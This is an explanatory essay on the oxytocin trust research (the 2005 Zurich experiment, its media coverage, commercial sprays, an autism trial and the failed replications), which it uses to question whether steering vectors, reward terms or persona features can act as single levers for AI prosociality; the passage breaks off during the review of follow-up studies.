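# Oxytocin, trust and single-lever approaches to AI prosociality

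## What is a single-lever approach to prosocial behaviour?

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, such as giving, cooperating, trusting or honouring trust. A single-lever approach is an attempt to change such a broad disposition by altering one variable. The best-known lever in humans is the hormone oxytocin. It became famous in 2005, when Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* that men who had taken a nasal dose sent more money to strangers. Large replications later failed to find the general effect, and as of 2026 only a disputed effect in one group of men remains. Researchers who want AI systems to have good values also have single levers: a direction added to a neural network's internal activity, one term in the score that guides its training, or a feature inside the network that is associated with a kind of character.

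The hope of finding a single lever for human prosociality extended well beyond economics laboratories. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu argued that altruism and the sense of justice have biological bases that drugs such as oxytocin can affect, and that democracies should explore biomedical ways to make citizens care about distant people and future generations. Scientific American's *"Moral Enhancement" Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact* called the idea of such a pill tantalizing and very likely wrong. Veljko Dubljević, who with Eric Racine reviewed four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation, told Medical Xpress in 2017 that people have found ways to manipulate morality, but asked whether manipulating it improves it.

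The same doubt applies to machines. If changing one variable makes a person or a language model hand over more money in an experiment, the reason could be concern for the other player, a more optimistic guess about how much will come back, indifference to loss, or a readiness to go along with whatever seems to be expected. These would lead to very different conduct elsewhere, so we can't infer a change in values from the extra money alone.

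### Trust, trustworthiness, altruism and cooperation

Researchers use terms such as "prosocial behaviour" and "altruism" loosely. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites an analysis by Pfattheicher and colleagues, who found no relevant definition in more than 74% of the articles they examined on these subjects. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, an article on rescue behaviour in ants, follows one common usage, in which prosocial behaviour includes both cooperation, which benefits both sides, and altruism, which benefits someone else at a loss or serious risk to the one who acts. The psychologist Daniel Batson instead defines altruism by its motive, as "motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare". A donor who gives a large sum in order to be admired is altruistic under the first definition but not under Batson's. The choice of definition also matters for a language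 model, because anyone can count what it gives, but that count doesn't reveal its motives, if it has any.

Trust and trustworthiness differ even more sharply. Trusting someone means putting something at their disposal with no guarantee of getting it back, and being trustworthy means honouring that trust even when keeping everything would benefit you more. *Does Short-Term Hunger Increase Trust and Trustworthiness in a High Trust Society?* points out that trusting can be self-interested if the other person is likely enough to reciprocate, whereas purely selfish motives cannot explain returning a favour to someone you will never meet again. So a rise in trust is not necessarily a moral improvement. It may just make a person easier to cheat, and Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish actors could exploit their finding.

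### The trust game and the dictator game

Most of the oxytocin evidence comes from the trust game, which *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced as the "investment game". In the version Kosfeld and colleagues used, two anonymous players, an investor and a trustee, each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, but not what the trustee then chooses to give back.

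Say the investor sends all 12. This is tripled to 36, so the trustee, who also started with 12, holds 48. If the trustee returns 24, both players finish with 24, twice what they started with. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor finishes with 0 and the trustee with 48. If the investor had sent nothing, both would have kept their 12.

If the investor sends *s* and the trustee returns *r*, the investor ends with 12 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 12 + 3*s* − *r*. Together they have 24 + 2*s*, so each unit sent makes the pair two units richer. The investor breaks even when *r* equals *s*, which is a third of the tripled money, and the players end with equal amounts when *r* equals 2*s*. But in a single anonymous round, a selfish trustee has no reason to return anything, and a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing.

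According to *Reciprocal Motives*, however, 28 of the 32 first movers in the basic version of the 1995 experiment sent more than the minimum of one dollar, and 11 of the 28 people who received that money sent back more than the first mover had sent. Strict anonymity and a single round ruled out reputation as a reason to invest, according to EconPort's teaching summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey of such experiments by the economist Colin Camerer, who judged that the return to trust is around zero and that this "seems fairly robust".

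The amount sent is therefore a measure of trust only in a loose sense. An investor may expect a profit, want to make a gift, or like to see the total grow. The dictator game removes the first of these motives. One player divides a sum and the other has no move, so the first player cannot be trusting the second to send anything back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version with 100 units in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They note that researchers commonly treat the size of the gift as the degree of altruism, because a purely self-interested player would give nothing. Human dictators give about 28% on average.

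A score in one of these games is a poor guide to a score in the other. Before Zhang and colleagues altered anything inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave away 46.4% of its money as a dictator, which is more than people typically give. As an investor in the trust game, it sent only 16.4%. Being this guarded is odd for a generous player, because money sent in the trust game is multiplied before the other player receives it.

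Questionnaire scores can be misleading about how a model will behave. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, compares models from a "prosocial" and an "antisocial" training condition with the original model. The antisocial models had the lower trust scores on a questionnaire, but they sent more money than the original model did when they knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour.

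### What oxytocin is

Oxytocin is a peptide, a short chain of nine amino acids. The brain produces most of it and uses it as a signal between nerve cells. It is also a hormone, travelling through the bloodstream to act on distant tissues. According to Nærland and Quintana's *How to improve oxytocin research for autism* (2021), researchers have known for more than a century that it helps start childbirth and make breastfeeding possible. Doctors give a synthetic form to speed up labour, in about half of American births according to Scientific American's *The Neurobiology of Trust*.

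Griesser, Bennett and colleagues, in *The power of caring touch*, trace oxytocin back to the regulation of water balance and metabolic stress, and say it later came to support grooming, food sharing and bonding. It is uncertain how far bonding depends on it. Marks (2023), in *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding*, reports that scientists removed the oxytocin receptor from voles, small rodents that mate for life. The animals still paired and gave birth, so a substance can influence a behaviour without being necessary for it.

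In the human trust studies, one group of volunteers takes oxytocin as a nasal spray, usually 24 international units, and the comparison group takes a spray without it.

### Three levers for AI systems

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, which a researcher adds to the model's activations as it runs. Researchers usually find one by recording the activations on text that shows a trait and on text that shows its absence or opposite, then subtracting the second from the first. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the main attraction is that the model needs no retraining. The researcher can also adjust the vector's strength or remove it. Proponents hope that a direction found with a few examples of a trait such as generosity will carry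 over to situations the examples didn't cover, and some have suspected that the method can adjust a network's goals. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finds the vectors effective on average but unreliable for many behaviours.

A reward term acts earlier, during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers collect human preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Designers can build this score from several components, and a reward term is one of them. In a toy example from *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), simulated agents could share food with a needy neighbour. They did not share when their reward depended only on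 their own bodily balance, even if they could observe the neighbour's state, but they began to share once the designers tied each agent's internal state to its neighbour's. People hope that a well-chosen term would build care for others into an AI system in the same way.

There are already reasons for caution about this approach. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the designers want. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who looks to human social instincts for a model, calls the question of what code would produce good prosocial motives "an unsolved problem" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Byrnes doesn't expect one signal to be enough in the brain either. In Byrnes's theory, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, hundreds or thousands of innate signals may train a single brain.

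A persona feature is a direction in a model's activations associated with a kind of character the model can play, such as a flatterer or a villain. Researchers can find one by the same subtraction or with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activations into many features, each active only occasionally and often interpretable. Adding a persona feature to a running model is a form of steering, so these two levers overlap. But a persona feature covers a broader range of behaviour. Proponents hope that shifting a model towards a good character would increase its honesty, kindness and restraint together, whereas a vector for generosity might increase only generosity.

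### Who has made the comparison before

Several writers have discussed hormones and AI together, mostly to recommend hormones as a model for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) argues that AI researchers should study oxytocin signalling so that they can build machines that bond with people. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes research in which simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine alter how a robot treats a particular user. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has made a related proposal, reported in Fortune (2025), that superintelligent systems should have maternal instincts, since a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that such instincts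 in humans are inseparable from body chemistry, according to TechCentral.ie's report of his critique.

The closest precedent is an argument among readers of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 online essay. One commenter likened steering vectors to drugs, with the vector's strength as the dose. Another replied that no drug makes you believe your name is Jonas Jarlsson, but a vector can carry content that specific. A third thought the brain's chemical signals "look a lot like steering vectors", and a fourth answered that the brain makes those signals itself, has developed with them, and sends them to far more of its cells than a vector reaches in a network. These are good objections, and any comparison between steering vectors and brain chemistry has to answer them.

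Researchers have begun to borrow methods from pharmacology too. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, distinguishes a vector's potency, the dose needed to produce an effect, from its efficacy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered two language models forty steering vectors to use on themselves, described in one version as drugs. The models often acted intoxicated even in a placebo condition that left their activations unchanged.

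None of these works draws a lesson from oxytocin's failed replications. Any such lesson is an inference, and the evidence on each side has to support it.

### Some statistical terms

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the hormone raises transfers by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals differ), an experiment with 30 people on the hormone and 30 on placebo has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the effect at the customary 5% significance threshold. With 64 people in each group, the chance is about 80%. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 30 people per group, a difference must exceed roughly 0.52 standard deviations to count as significant, so if the true effect is 0.2, any significant increase a study finds will be at least two and a half times too large.

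Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which stops them from trying several analyses and keeping the one that worked. The psychologist Michael McCullough, quoted in Gizmodo, wanted perhaps five large, coordinated, preregistered replications of the 2005 experiment before he would believe in it. Preregistration is also used in steering research. Pinto preregistered a method for forecasting how a vector's potency would shift between settings, and published the result when the method failed on new cases. In a registered report, a journal or review body also accepts the hypotheses and analysis before anyone collects data, so a dull result is as publishable as an exciting one.

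A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. To test whether an effect is too small to matter, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about and run an equivalence test against it. For example, the minimum might be one unit in the trust game. If the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 0.9, the test rules out an effect that matters. A range from a fall of 2 to a rise of 3 would be inconclusive.

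Finally, a moderator is a feature of the person or the setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. For instance, oxytocin might raise trust only in people who start out distrustful. Some moderators are real, but researchers who hope for an effect also tend to find moderators when the main effect has disappeared. Someone who checks twenty unrelated subgroups at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, so it matters a lot whether the researcher named the subgroup in advance.

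## What did the 2005 experiment find, and how did oxytocin become known as a trust hormone?

Kosfeld and colleagues recruited 194 healthy male students, 22 years old on average, from universities in Zurich. Of these, 128 played the trust game and 66 took part in a separate experiment on risk. Each man sprayed three puffs into each nostril, which gave him either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo with the same inactive ingredients. The researchers assigned the sprays at random, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew who got which.

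The game began 50 minutes later. While they waited, the men filled in questionnaires and spent five minutes at shared tables, where they could talk. The researchers included the time at the tables because social surroundings affect what oxytocin does in animals. They told the men that nobody would play against someone from his own table.

Each investor then made four decisions, each with a different anonymous trustee, and did not learn between rounds what the trustees had sent back. The stakes were small. One unit was worth 0.40 Swiss francs, so a man who sent all 12 units risked 4.80 francs, and he received 80 francs for taking part.

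The researchers excluded 16 men, most of them for using the spray incorrectly, which left 29 investors in each group of the trust game. In the oxytocin group, 13 of the 29 (45%) sent everything they had in all four rounds, compared with 6 of 29 (21%) in the placebo group. Another 21% of the oxytocin group averaged less than 8 units, compared with 45% of the placebo group. The mean transfer was 9.6 units with oxytocin and 8.1 with placebo. Kosfeld and colleagues reported a 17% increase, presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

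The statistical support for this difference is thin. The P-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the hormone does nothing, was 0.029, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, gives about 0.058, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. The researchers had predicted an increase based on animal research, and such a prediction is the usual justification for a one-sided test, but they used two-sided tests for every other comparison of two groups in the paper. McCullough, in *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, wrote that strict statisticians could reasonably say the experiment had not found anything that needed replicating.

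The published means and standard deviations also leave the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about zero to about three units, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise in transfers of more than a third. A printing error made the result look slightly clearer than it was, because the chart in the journal left out three placebo investors who had each sent 10 units on average, well above their group's mean. The researchers later issued a corrected chart and explained that their tests had included all three men.

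### What the controls rule out

An investor on oxytocin might send more money only because the hormone makes him more willing to take risks. To check this, Kosfeld and colleagues ran the risk experiment, in which the investor put 0, 4, 8 or 12 units into a project and a random mechanism, instead of another person, determined the return. The mechanism reproduced the returns that real trustees had given, so the odds at each level were the same as in the trust game.

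| | Trust game, oxytocin | Trust game, placebo | Risk experiment, oxytocin | Risk experiment, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 29 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Mean transfer (units) | 9.6 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Median transfer (units) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation (units) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Oxytocin made no difference when the risk came from chance. Both groups sent 7.5 units on average, and 10% of the men on oxytocin chose the maximum, compared with 45% in the trust game. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that the hormone specifically affects people's willingness to take social risks.

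This control is clever, but it supports the conclusion less firmly than the matching averages suggest. Showing that oxytocin works in one game and not the other requires testing whether its effect is larger in the first, and Kosfeld and colleagues did not report that test. On their published figures, the effect was 1.5 units larger in the trust game, with a standard error of about 1.2, which is compatible with no difference. They did find a clear difference between the two oxytocin groups (P = 0.010), but that comparison mixes the hormone's effect with any other effect of playing against a person rather than against chance.

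The risk experiment also helps rule out a change in mood as the explanation, since a spray that cheered or calmed the men should have done so in both games. The researchers measured mood and calmness by questionnaire before the spray and again just before play, and found no significant change in the men who took oxytocin.

Greater optimism about others does not seem to explain why the men on oxytocin handed over more money. After every decision, each investor stated how much he expected to get back, and the expectations of the two groups did not differ significantly at any level of transfer.

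Kosfeld and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that oxytocin reduces betrayal aversion, the special dislike of being cheated by a person as opposed to losing by bad luck. They recognised a problem with this. Nobody can betray an investor in the risk experiment, so if oxytocin only removed the fear of betrayal, men on oxytocin should have sent about the same amount in both games, yet they sent more in the trust game. The researchers therefore suggested that investors also like to increase the total available to both players. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, wrote that other research had ruled out this motive as the explanation for generous investing. If they are right, the 2005 paper does not fully explain its main result.

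Investors who showed more trust, by transferring 12 units instead of 4 or 8, also earned slightly less on average and ran a greater risk of getting very little back. The trustees kept all the extra money that the larger transfers created, and slightly more.

### The trustees returned no more

The trustees had also taken oxytocin or placebo, so the experiment tested trustworthiness as well as trust. The two groups of trustees returned statistically indistinguishable amounts, whether the investor had sent 4, 8 or 12 units. If oxytocin made people kinder in general, the trustees who took it should have returned more. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that "oxytocin does not increase the general inclination to behave prosocially."

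The researchers suggested that the contrast arose because an investor has to make the first move towards a stranger, whereas a trustee responds to the investor's move. In animals, oxytocin promotes approach by reducing defensive behaviour, and they knew of no evidence that it affects reciprocity.

Their conclusion is a little too strong, because a study with only about 30 trustees in each group can easily miss a moderate effect. But the experiment does not support the idea that oxytocin makes people more honest or more generous. The hormone had no detectable effect on the trustee's decision, which is the more obviously moral of the two.

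The paper's title, however, is *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, which leaves out that all the participants were men and that only investors changed their behaviour. In the abstract, Kosfeld and colleagues described the risk experiment but not the result for trustees, so the most important qualification was missing from the parts of the paper that most people read. They ended the abstract by suggesting that oxytocin has an essential role in "prosocial approach behaviour". "Approach" narrows the phrase to overcoming the avoidance of others, but a hurried reader would probably notice only "prosocial".

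### From animal brains to human noses

The idea that oxytocin might affect trust came from research on other mammals. Nave and colleagues describe two of the main findings. Female rats began to mother orphaned pups after oxytocin was injected into their brains, and oxytocin in the brains of female voles led them to prefer a particular partner. Kosfeld and colleagues reasoned that the hormone lets animals overcome their natural reluctance to approach one another, and that lending money to a stranger might require something similar.

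That is a large extrapolation from how a rat treats her pups. Nave and colleagues point out that oxytocin is also involved in mothers' aggression and in avoiding infection. Both could make an animal warier of strangers, so a researcher who started from those findings might have predicted that oxytocin would reduce trust.

Another problem was that the animal experiments put oxytocin directly into the brain, while the human ones put it up the nose. Kosfeld and colleagues relied on a 2002 study for the claim that such molecules reach the brain this way. According to Nave and colleagues, that study measured vasopressin, a similar hormone, and they knew of no independent replication. They found only one experiment that had measured oxytocin in human cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, after a nasal dose. It had three treated participants and one control. Their oxytocin levels rose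 only after 75 minutes, but the investors in Zurich had started to play 50 minutes after their dose.

None of this shows that the spray doesn't work. Two of three small studies in macaque monkeys found more oxytocin in the cerebrospinal fluid after a nasal dose. But in 2005 it was only an assumption that the hormone had reached the investors' brains, and newspapers soon reported it as fact.

### The blood tests

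Paul Zak, an economist at Claremont Graduate University in California who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had already been measuring oxytocin in the blood of people who had just played the trust game. Newspapers were covering this work by November 2003. The Vindicator's *Hormones and trust in people* reported that people who returned more money to a partner had higher levels of the hormone.

The full study, *Oxytocin is associated with human trustworthiness* (Zak, Kurzban and Matzner, 2005), appeared two years later. Students in Los Angeles played for $10 each. In one condition, the first player chose how much to send. In the other, the first player drew a numbered ball from an urn and had to send that amount, so the transfer did not signal trust. The average transfer was almost the same in both conditions, but the second players returned 41% of what they received when the first player had chosen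 the amount and 25% when it had been drawn from the urn. Their blood also contained 41% more oxytocin in the first condition.

The hormone result was about as fragile as the one from Zurich. Zak and colleagues reported P = 0.049 on a one-sided test, roughly 0.1 on a two-sided one, and the urn condition had only 19 second players. They wrote that oxytocin might have caused the trustworthy behaviour, or the behaviour might have raised oxytocin. They favoured the first explanation but said they could not yet tell which was correct.

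They also checked the first players, and found no relation between a player's oxytocin and how much that player sent. The blood study therefore linked oxytocin only to trustworthiness, while the spray study, published in the same year, linked it only to trust. The two results can be reconciled, since a hormone that rises after an event need not have the same effect when an experimenter supplies it beforehand. But together they don't show that oxytocin promotes both, because each study failed to find the link that the other reported.

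### Newspapers and body sprays

Journalists covered the Zurich experiment at once. Hopkin (2005) wrote in *Trust in a bottle*, for Nature's own news service, that it seemed possible to bottle trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Find Trust to Be a Hormonal Affair* described the essence of trust as a chemical that could be "distilled into a nasal spray". An Associated Press story in the Southeast Missourian opened with the possibility of abuse, and CBS News's version, *Is Hormone 'Trust In A Bottle?'*, mentioned con artists and sleazy politicians.

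These reports all accurately described the control in which chance or a computer replaced the trustee, and CBS News gave the investors' results almost in full. But Hopkin, the Los Angeles Times, CBS News and Wong, in *Hormone Spray Elicits Trust in Humans* for Scientific American, all left out the trustees' result. Science News, in *Investing on a Whiff*, did report that oxytocin had influenced only the investors, but it wrongly described the players as sitting face to face when they were anonymous.

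News coverage in the same week left out the doubt about whether the spray reaches the brain. CBS News wrote that the hormone "crossed the blood-brain barrier", and Hopkin reported the researchers' explanation that such chemicals enter the brain easily when sniffed.

The scientists themselves helped widen the claim. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected the effect to apply to all kinds of social interaction in which someone could abuse your trust, though he called this a conjecture. Zak told the newspaper that people set off the same signal in one another all the time by making eye contact or shaking hands, though the experiment had involved neither. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga said it was too soon to know whether the hormone would have such an effect outside the laboratory.

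A product went on sale within seven months. On 26 December 2005, Vero Labs announced a spray called Liquid Trust in *NEW YEAR'S RESOLUTION 2006*, citing the Nature paper as the research behind it. The company claimed that scientists had proved that oxytocin "controls who we trust" and that the volunteers had inhaled it while listening to a sales pitch, although the experiment involved no sales pitch. It also reported that 45% of the people given oxytocin had handed over all their cash, but not that 21% of the placebo group had done the same.

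Liquid Trust also reversed the roles in the experiment. In Zurich, the men who inhaled the hormone became more trusting, whereas customers were supposed to put this body spray on themselves so that other people would trust them. According to The Neurocritic's *Paul Zak Oxytocin Skeptic* (2012), Zak called the product "totally bogus" in the Boston Globe because nobody could get enough of the hormone to the brain by sniffing a shirt collar.

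Companies kept selling oxytocin sprays despite his objection. The Conversation's *The dark side of the love drug* reported that Liquid Trust sold for $29.95 for a two-week supply or $179.95 for a year's, and found no evidence that spraying it on clothes works. Vero Labs later sold a $79 spray called Connekt that was meant to strengthen bonds at work, according to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*. Some sprays may not have contained any oxytocin. Stanford University Press' *Chapter 8 Excerpt for Love Drugs* cites an Amazon customer who claimed to be a university researcher and to have tested a spray called OxyLuv, with results "consistent with tap water". An anonymous review is weak evidence, but buyers had little other evidence.

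### "The moral molecule"

In these early years Zak often tried to calm the excitement. When a British newspaper ran a headline about a drug that could "cure" shyness, he told ABC News in 2008 that the hormone "does not cure anything", and he suspected a large placebo effect behind Liquid Trust. The Neurocritic compared these remarks with what Zak was writing four years later, which differed sharply.

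The change was already clear in *Trust, morality -- and oxytocin?* (Zak, 2011), the talk that made the idea famous. Zak told the audience that he had looked for a "moral molecule" for ten years and found it, and he held up a syringe of oxytocin. He said he had started with a single virtue, trustworthiness, because morality was too large to study all at once. Describing the blood tests, he said that the more money people received, the more oxytocin their brains produced, although he had measured it in their blood.

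Zak then acknowledged that the blood tests showed only an association, and that to find out whether oxytocin caused trustworthiness he would have to give people the hormone directly. He and his colleagues had done this in Zurich, where the trustees on oxytocin were no more trustworthy than the others. But Zak told the audience only about the investors. He said oxytocin had more than doubled the number who sent all their money, and so it was "the trust molecule". He had answered a question about trustworthiness with a result about trust, and few listeners can have noticed, because the words are so alike.

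To extend his claims from trust to morality, Zak cited further experiments from his laboratory, in which oxytocin had raised gifts of money by 80% and donations to charity by 50%. Unlike the Zurich experiment, these measured generosity, so they need to be considered separately. He also recommended eight hugs a day. TED's page for Zak's talk now shows about 1.9 million views and includes a warning that other scientists in the field have challenged his research and statements.

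Zak's book, *The Moral Molecule*, followed in 2012. In an excerpt reprinted by The Neurocritic, he wrote that oxytocin appears to account for why some people give freely and others are cold-hearted, why some husbands are more faithful than others, and why women tend to be nicer than men. The Zurich experiment included no women, so it could not have shown anything about the last of these. The publisher went further in its description of the 2013 edition, calling oxytocin a "master switch" that makes people loving when it is on and violent and greedy when it is off. The dust jacket advertised a new science of "What Makes Us Good or Evil", according to The Hedgehog Review's *Science and Moral Life* (2013).

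Critics had objected before the book came out. In Conlisk (2011), *Professor Zak's empirical studies on trust and oxytocin*, the economist John Conlisk judged some of the conclusions in Zak's studies "too enthusiastic". The science journalist Ed Yong was blunter in Yong (2012), *Return of the Oxycautioner*, where he wrote that oxytocin does not underlie the virtues that hold societies together.

Scientists meanwhile kept citing the original paper. McCullough counted 1,673 citations in Google Scholar by December 2013. For comparison, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had 9,130 after sixty years. Some of the citations to the oxytocin paper came from people who doubted the result, but Nave and colleagues found that the early studies had inspired work in fields from psychiatry to public policy, including proposals to use oxytocin in couples therapy and to encourage prosocial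 behaviour in people with autism.

### The trial in autistic children

Kosfeld and colleagues ended their 2005 paper by suggesting that the result might lead to useful research on social phobia and autism, and Fehr told Hopkin that more trust might help people with these conditions. Neither was a claim that the spray would work as a treatment. But thousands of autistic children received prescriptions for it before anyone had tested it adequately, according to a Duke Health statement quoting Jeremy Veenstra-VanderWeele, one of the investigators in the largest trial.

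Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues reported that trial in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021). They cited the Zurich experiment and three others to support the statement that nasal oxytocin increases "social affiliation, social memory, and empathy" in people without such conditions. By then, larger transfers by some male investors in an anonymous game had become part of the evidence that oxytocin increases social affiliation in general. There were also other reasons for the trial. Single doses had improved some measures of social understanding in autistic people, and small trials lasting weeks or months had given mixed results.

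Between 2014 and 2017, Sikich and colleagues enrolled 290 autistic children and teenagers, aged 3 to 17, at seven American medical centres. About half spoke fluently, and the rest spoke little or not at all. The researchers randomly assigned 146 participants to oxytocin and 144 to placebo, to be taken as a nasal spray every day for 24 weeks. The target dose of oxytocin was 48 international units a day, twice the single dose the investors in Zurich had taken, and doctors could raise it to 80. Families and doctors did not know which spray a child was getting, and when they guessed at the end, they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

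The main outcome was a 13-item questionnaire on social withdrawal, which parents or other caregivers filled in. Scores run from 0 to 39, with lower scores meaning less withdrawal. Over the 24 weeks, the average score fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with placebo. The difference of 0.2 points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 points in favour of oxytocin to 1.0 against it (P = 0.61). Measures of social motivation, sociability and IQ showed no benefit either.

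This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary non-significant result. Sikich and colleagues decided when planning the trial that a 5-point difference would matter to patients. The largest benefit inside the confidence interval is less than a third of that, so the trial comes close to showing that daily oxytocin has no worthwhile effect on this measure in autistic children as a group.

The placebo result may also explain why the treatment had seemed promising. Children on the placebo improved by 3.5 points from a typical starting score of 11. A parent who gave a child the real spray at home would probably have seen a similar improvement and could reasonably have credited the hormone.

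The spray was fairly safe. Unwanted effects occurred in 82% of the oxytocin group and 83% of the placebo group, although restlessness, increased appetite and a few other complaints were more common with oxytocin. The investigators attributed one serious event to oxytocin, an accident that happened when a participant became drowsy while driving.

Some researchers think oxytocin could still have a narrower effect. The Transmitter's *Intranasal oxytocin ineffective for autism in large trial* reported that the spray might help a subset of autistic people. MGH Psych News' *Intranasal Oxytocin and Social Functioning in Autism Spectrum Disorder* summarises an editorial in which the neuroscientist Daniel Geschwind suggested that oxytocin might work only at certain stages of development, or only together with social skills training. Sikich and colleagues cautioned that nobody had validated their version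 of the questionnaire, that their spray was more concentrated than the one in many earlier studies, and that an early benefit might have faded over 24 weeks.

These suggestions are reasonable, but the trial gave little support to some of them. The spray did not clearly help fluent speakers, children who spoke little, or those who started with more severe withdrawal. One earlier trial had found a benefit only after adjusting for the children's initial blood oxytocin levels, but Sikich and colleagues found none when they made the same adjustment. Linmarie Sikich, who led the trial, told Duke Health that further study was unlikely. In Britain, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reported the editorial's judgement that the results do not support the unlicensed use of oxytocin for autism. The spray is still on sale.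 Empower Pharmacy, an American pharmacy, describes its use as investigational in an undated listing, *Oxytocin Nasal Spray*.

In the trial, children with autism took oxytocin for months and their parents rated how withdrawn they were, so it did not test whether the hormone increases trust. A small effect on healthy men in an investment game could be real even if oxytocin is useless as a treatment for autism.

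### How the original researchers have replied

By 2015 several teams had failed to reproduce the general effect on trust, and two of the original authors have responded very differently.

Zak has stood by his work. Zak (2017) wrote that many others had "replicated and extended" his early findings that the brain releases oxytocin when someone trusts us and that this motivates us to reciprocate. In a reply to a sympathetic but sceptical blogger, published in Darwinian Conservatism's *Paul Zak on Oxytocin as the Moral Molecule for Smithian Liberalism* (2019), he argued that science works by consensus, that one paper failing to replicate does not worry him, and that other researchers have confirmed most of what he has done over almost twenty years. He added that his critics had written a single paper on oxytocin. He has continued to publish on the hormone, and his Center for Neuroeconomics Studies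 lists a 2021 paper on oxytocin and people's engagement with brands.

He is right that a body of research can survive the loss of one experiment. But the single paper he dismissed was a review in which Nave and colleagues examined the spray, blood and genetic studies together and found no robust link between oxytocin and trust in any of them. They also objected that the usual ways of measuring oxytocin in blood are unreliable. If they are right, further studies with the same method would not make the case much stronger, so counting the papers on each side does not answer the objection.

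In a 2015 remark that Darwinian Conservatism quotes from the Atlantic, Fehr conceded that there were "no robust replications of our original study" and that people should be cautious about the claim until there were. In August 2026, he and three colleagues published an experiment on men who are slow to trust others, and reported that oxytocin increased trust in that group. The University of Zurich's announcement, AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, acknowledges that the findings are evidence against a general effect.

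Fehr still does not know how the hormone would do this. He now suggests that it may reduce the fear of being cheated, as he and his colleagues proposed in 2005, or strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate. Investors in the original experiment stated their expectations after every decision, and those on oxytocin did not expect significantly more cooperation than the others.

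## Why did the general effect on trust fail to replicate?

By 2015, when Fehr conceded that nobody had robustly replicated the Zurich result, researchers had studied oxytocin and trust in three ways. Some gave people the spray and recorded how much they invested. Others measured the oxytocin already in people's blood and compared it with how they played. A third group asked whether people were more trusting if they had certain variants of the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts on cells. Nave and colleagues covered all three approaches in their 2015 review, and the evidence failed for a different reason in each.

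### The first follow-up experiments

In 2013, McCullough, one of the three reviewers, had already scored five later trust-game experiments, none of which was an exact copy of the original. In the first, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008) had 49 men play in a brain scanner. Oxytocin made no meaningful difference in the first six games. The men then learned that only half of their trustees had sent anything back, and in the next six games those on oxytocin sent significantly more than those on placebo. McCullough counted this as half a success and half a failure.

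Mikolajczak and colleagues (2010) told their 60 male investors that some partners were reliable and others unreliable. They reported that oxytocin increased transfers only to the reliable partners, which McCullough counted as three-quarters of a success. The other three experiments found no effect. Barraza tested 66 men. Klackl and colleagues tested 40 in a fairly close copy of the Baumgartner experiment, and oxytocin made no difference even after the bad news about the trustees. Ebert and colleagues tested 26 people, most of them women and half of them with borderline personality disorder. These results brought the total to 1.25 successes and 3.75 failures.

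McCullough admitted that other people might score the studies differently, but the laboratory that ran the most favourable one has since corrected it in *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?* (Lane, Luminet and colleagues, 2016). The original analysis had treated each man's repeated decisions as if they came from different people. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant (P = 0.29), and they wrote that their published results "appear to be erroneous". The only significant effect left was on decisions with a computer partner, whereas in the Zurich experiment the hormone had made no difference when chance replaced the trustee. If we rescore the corrected study as a failure, McCullough's total becomes half a success and four and a half failures.

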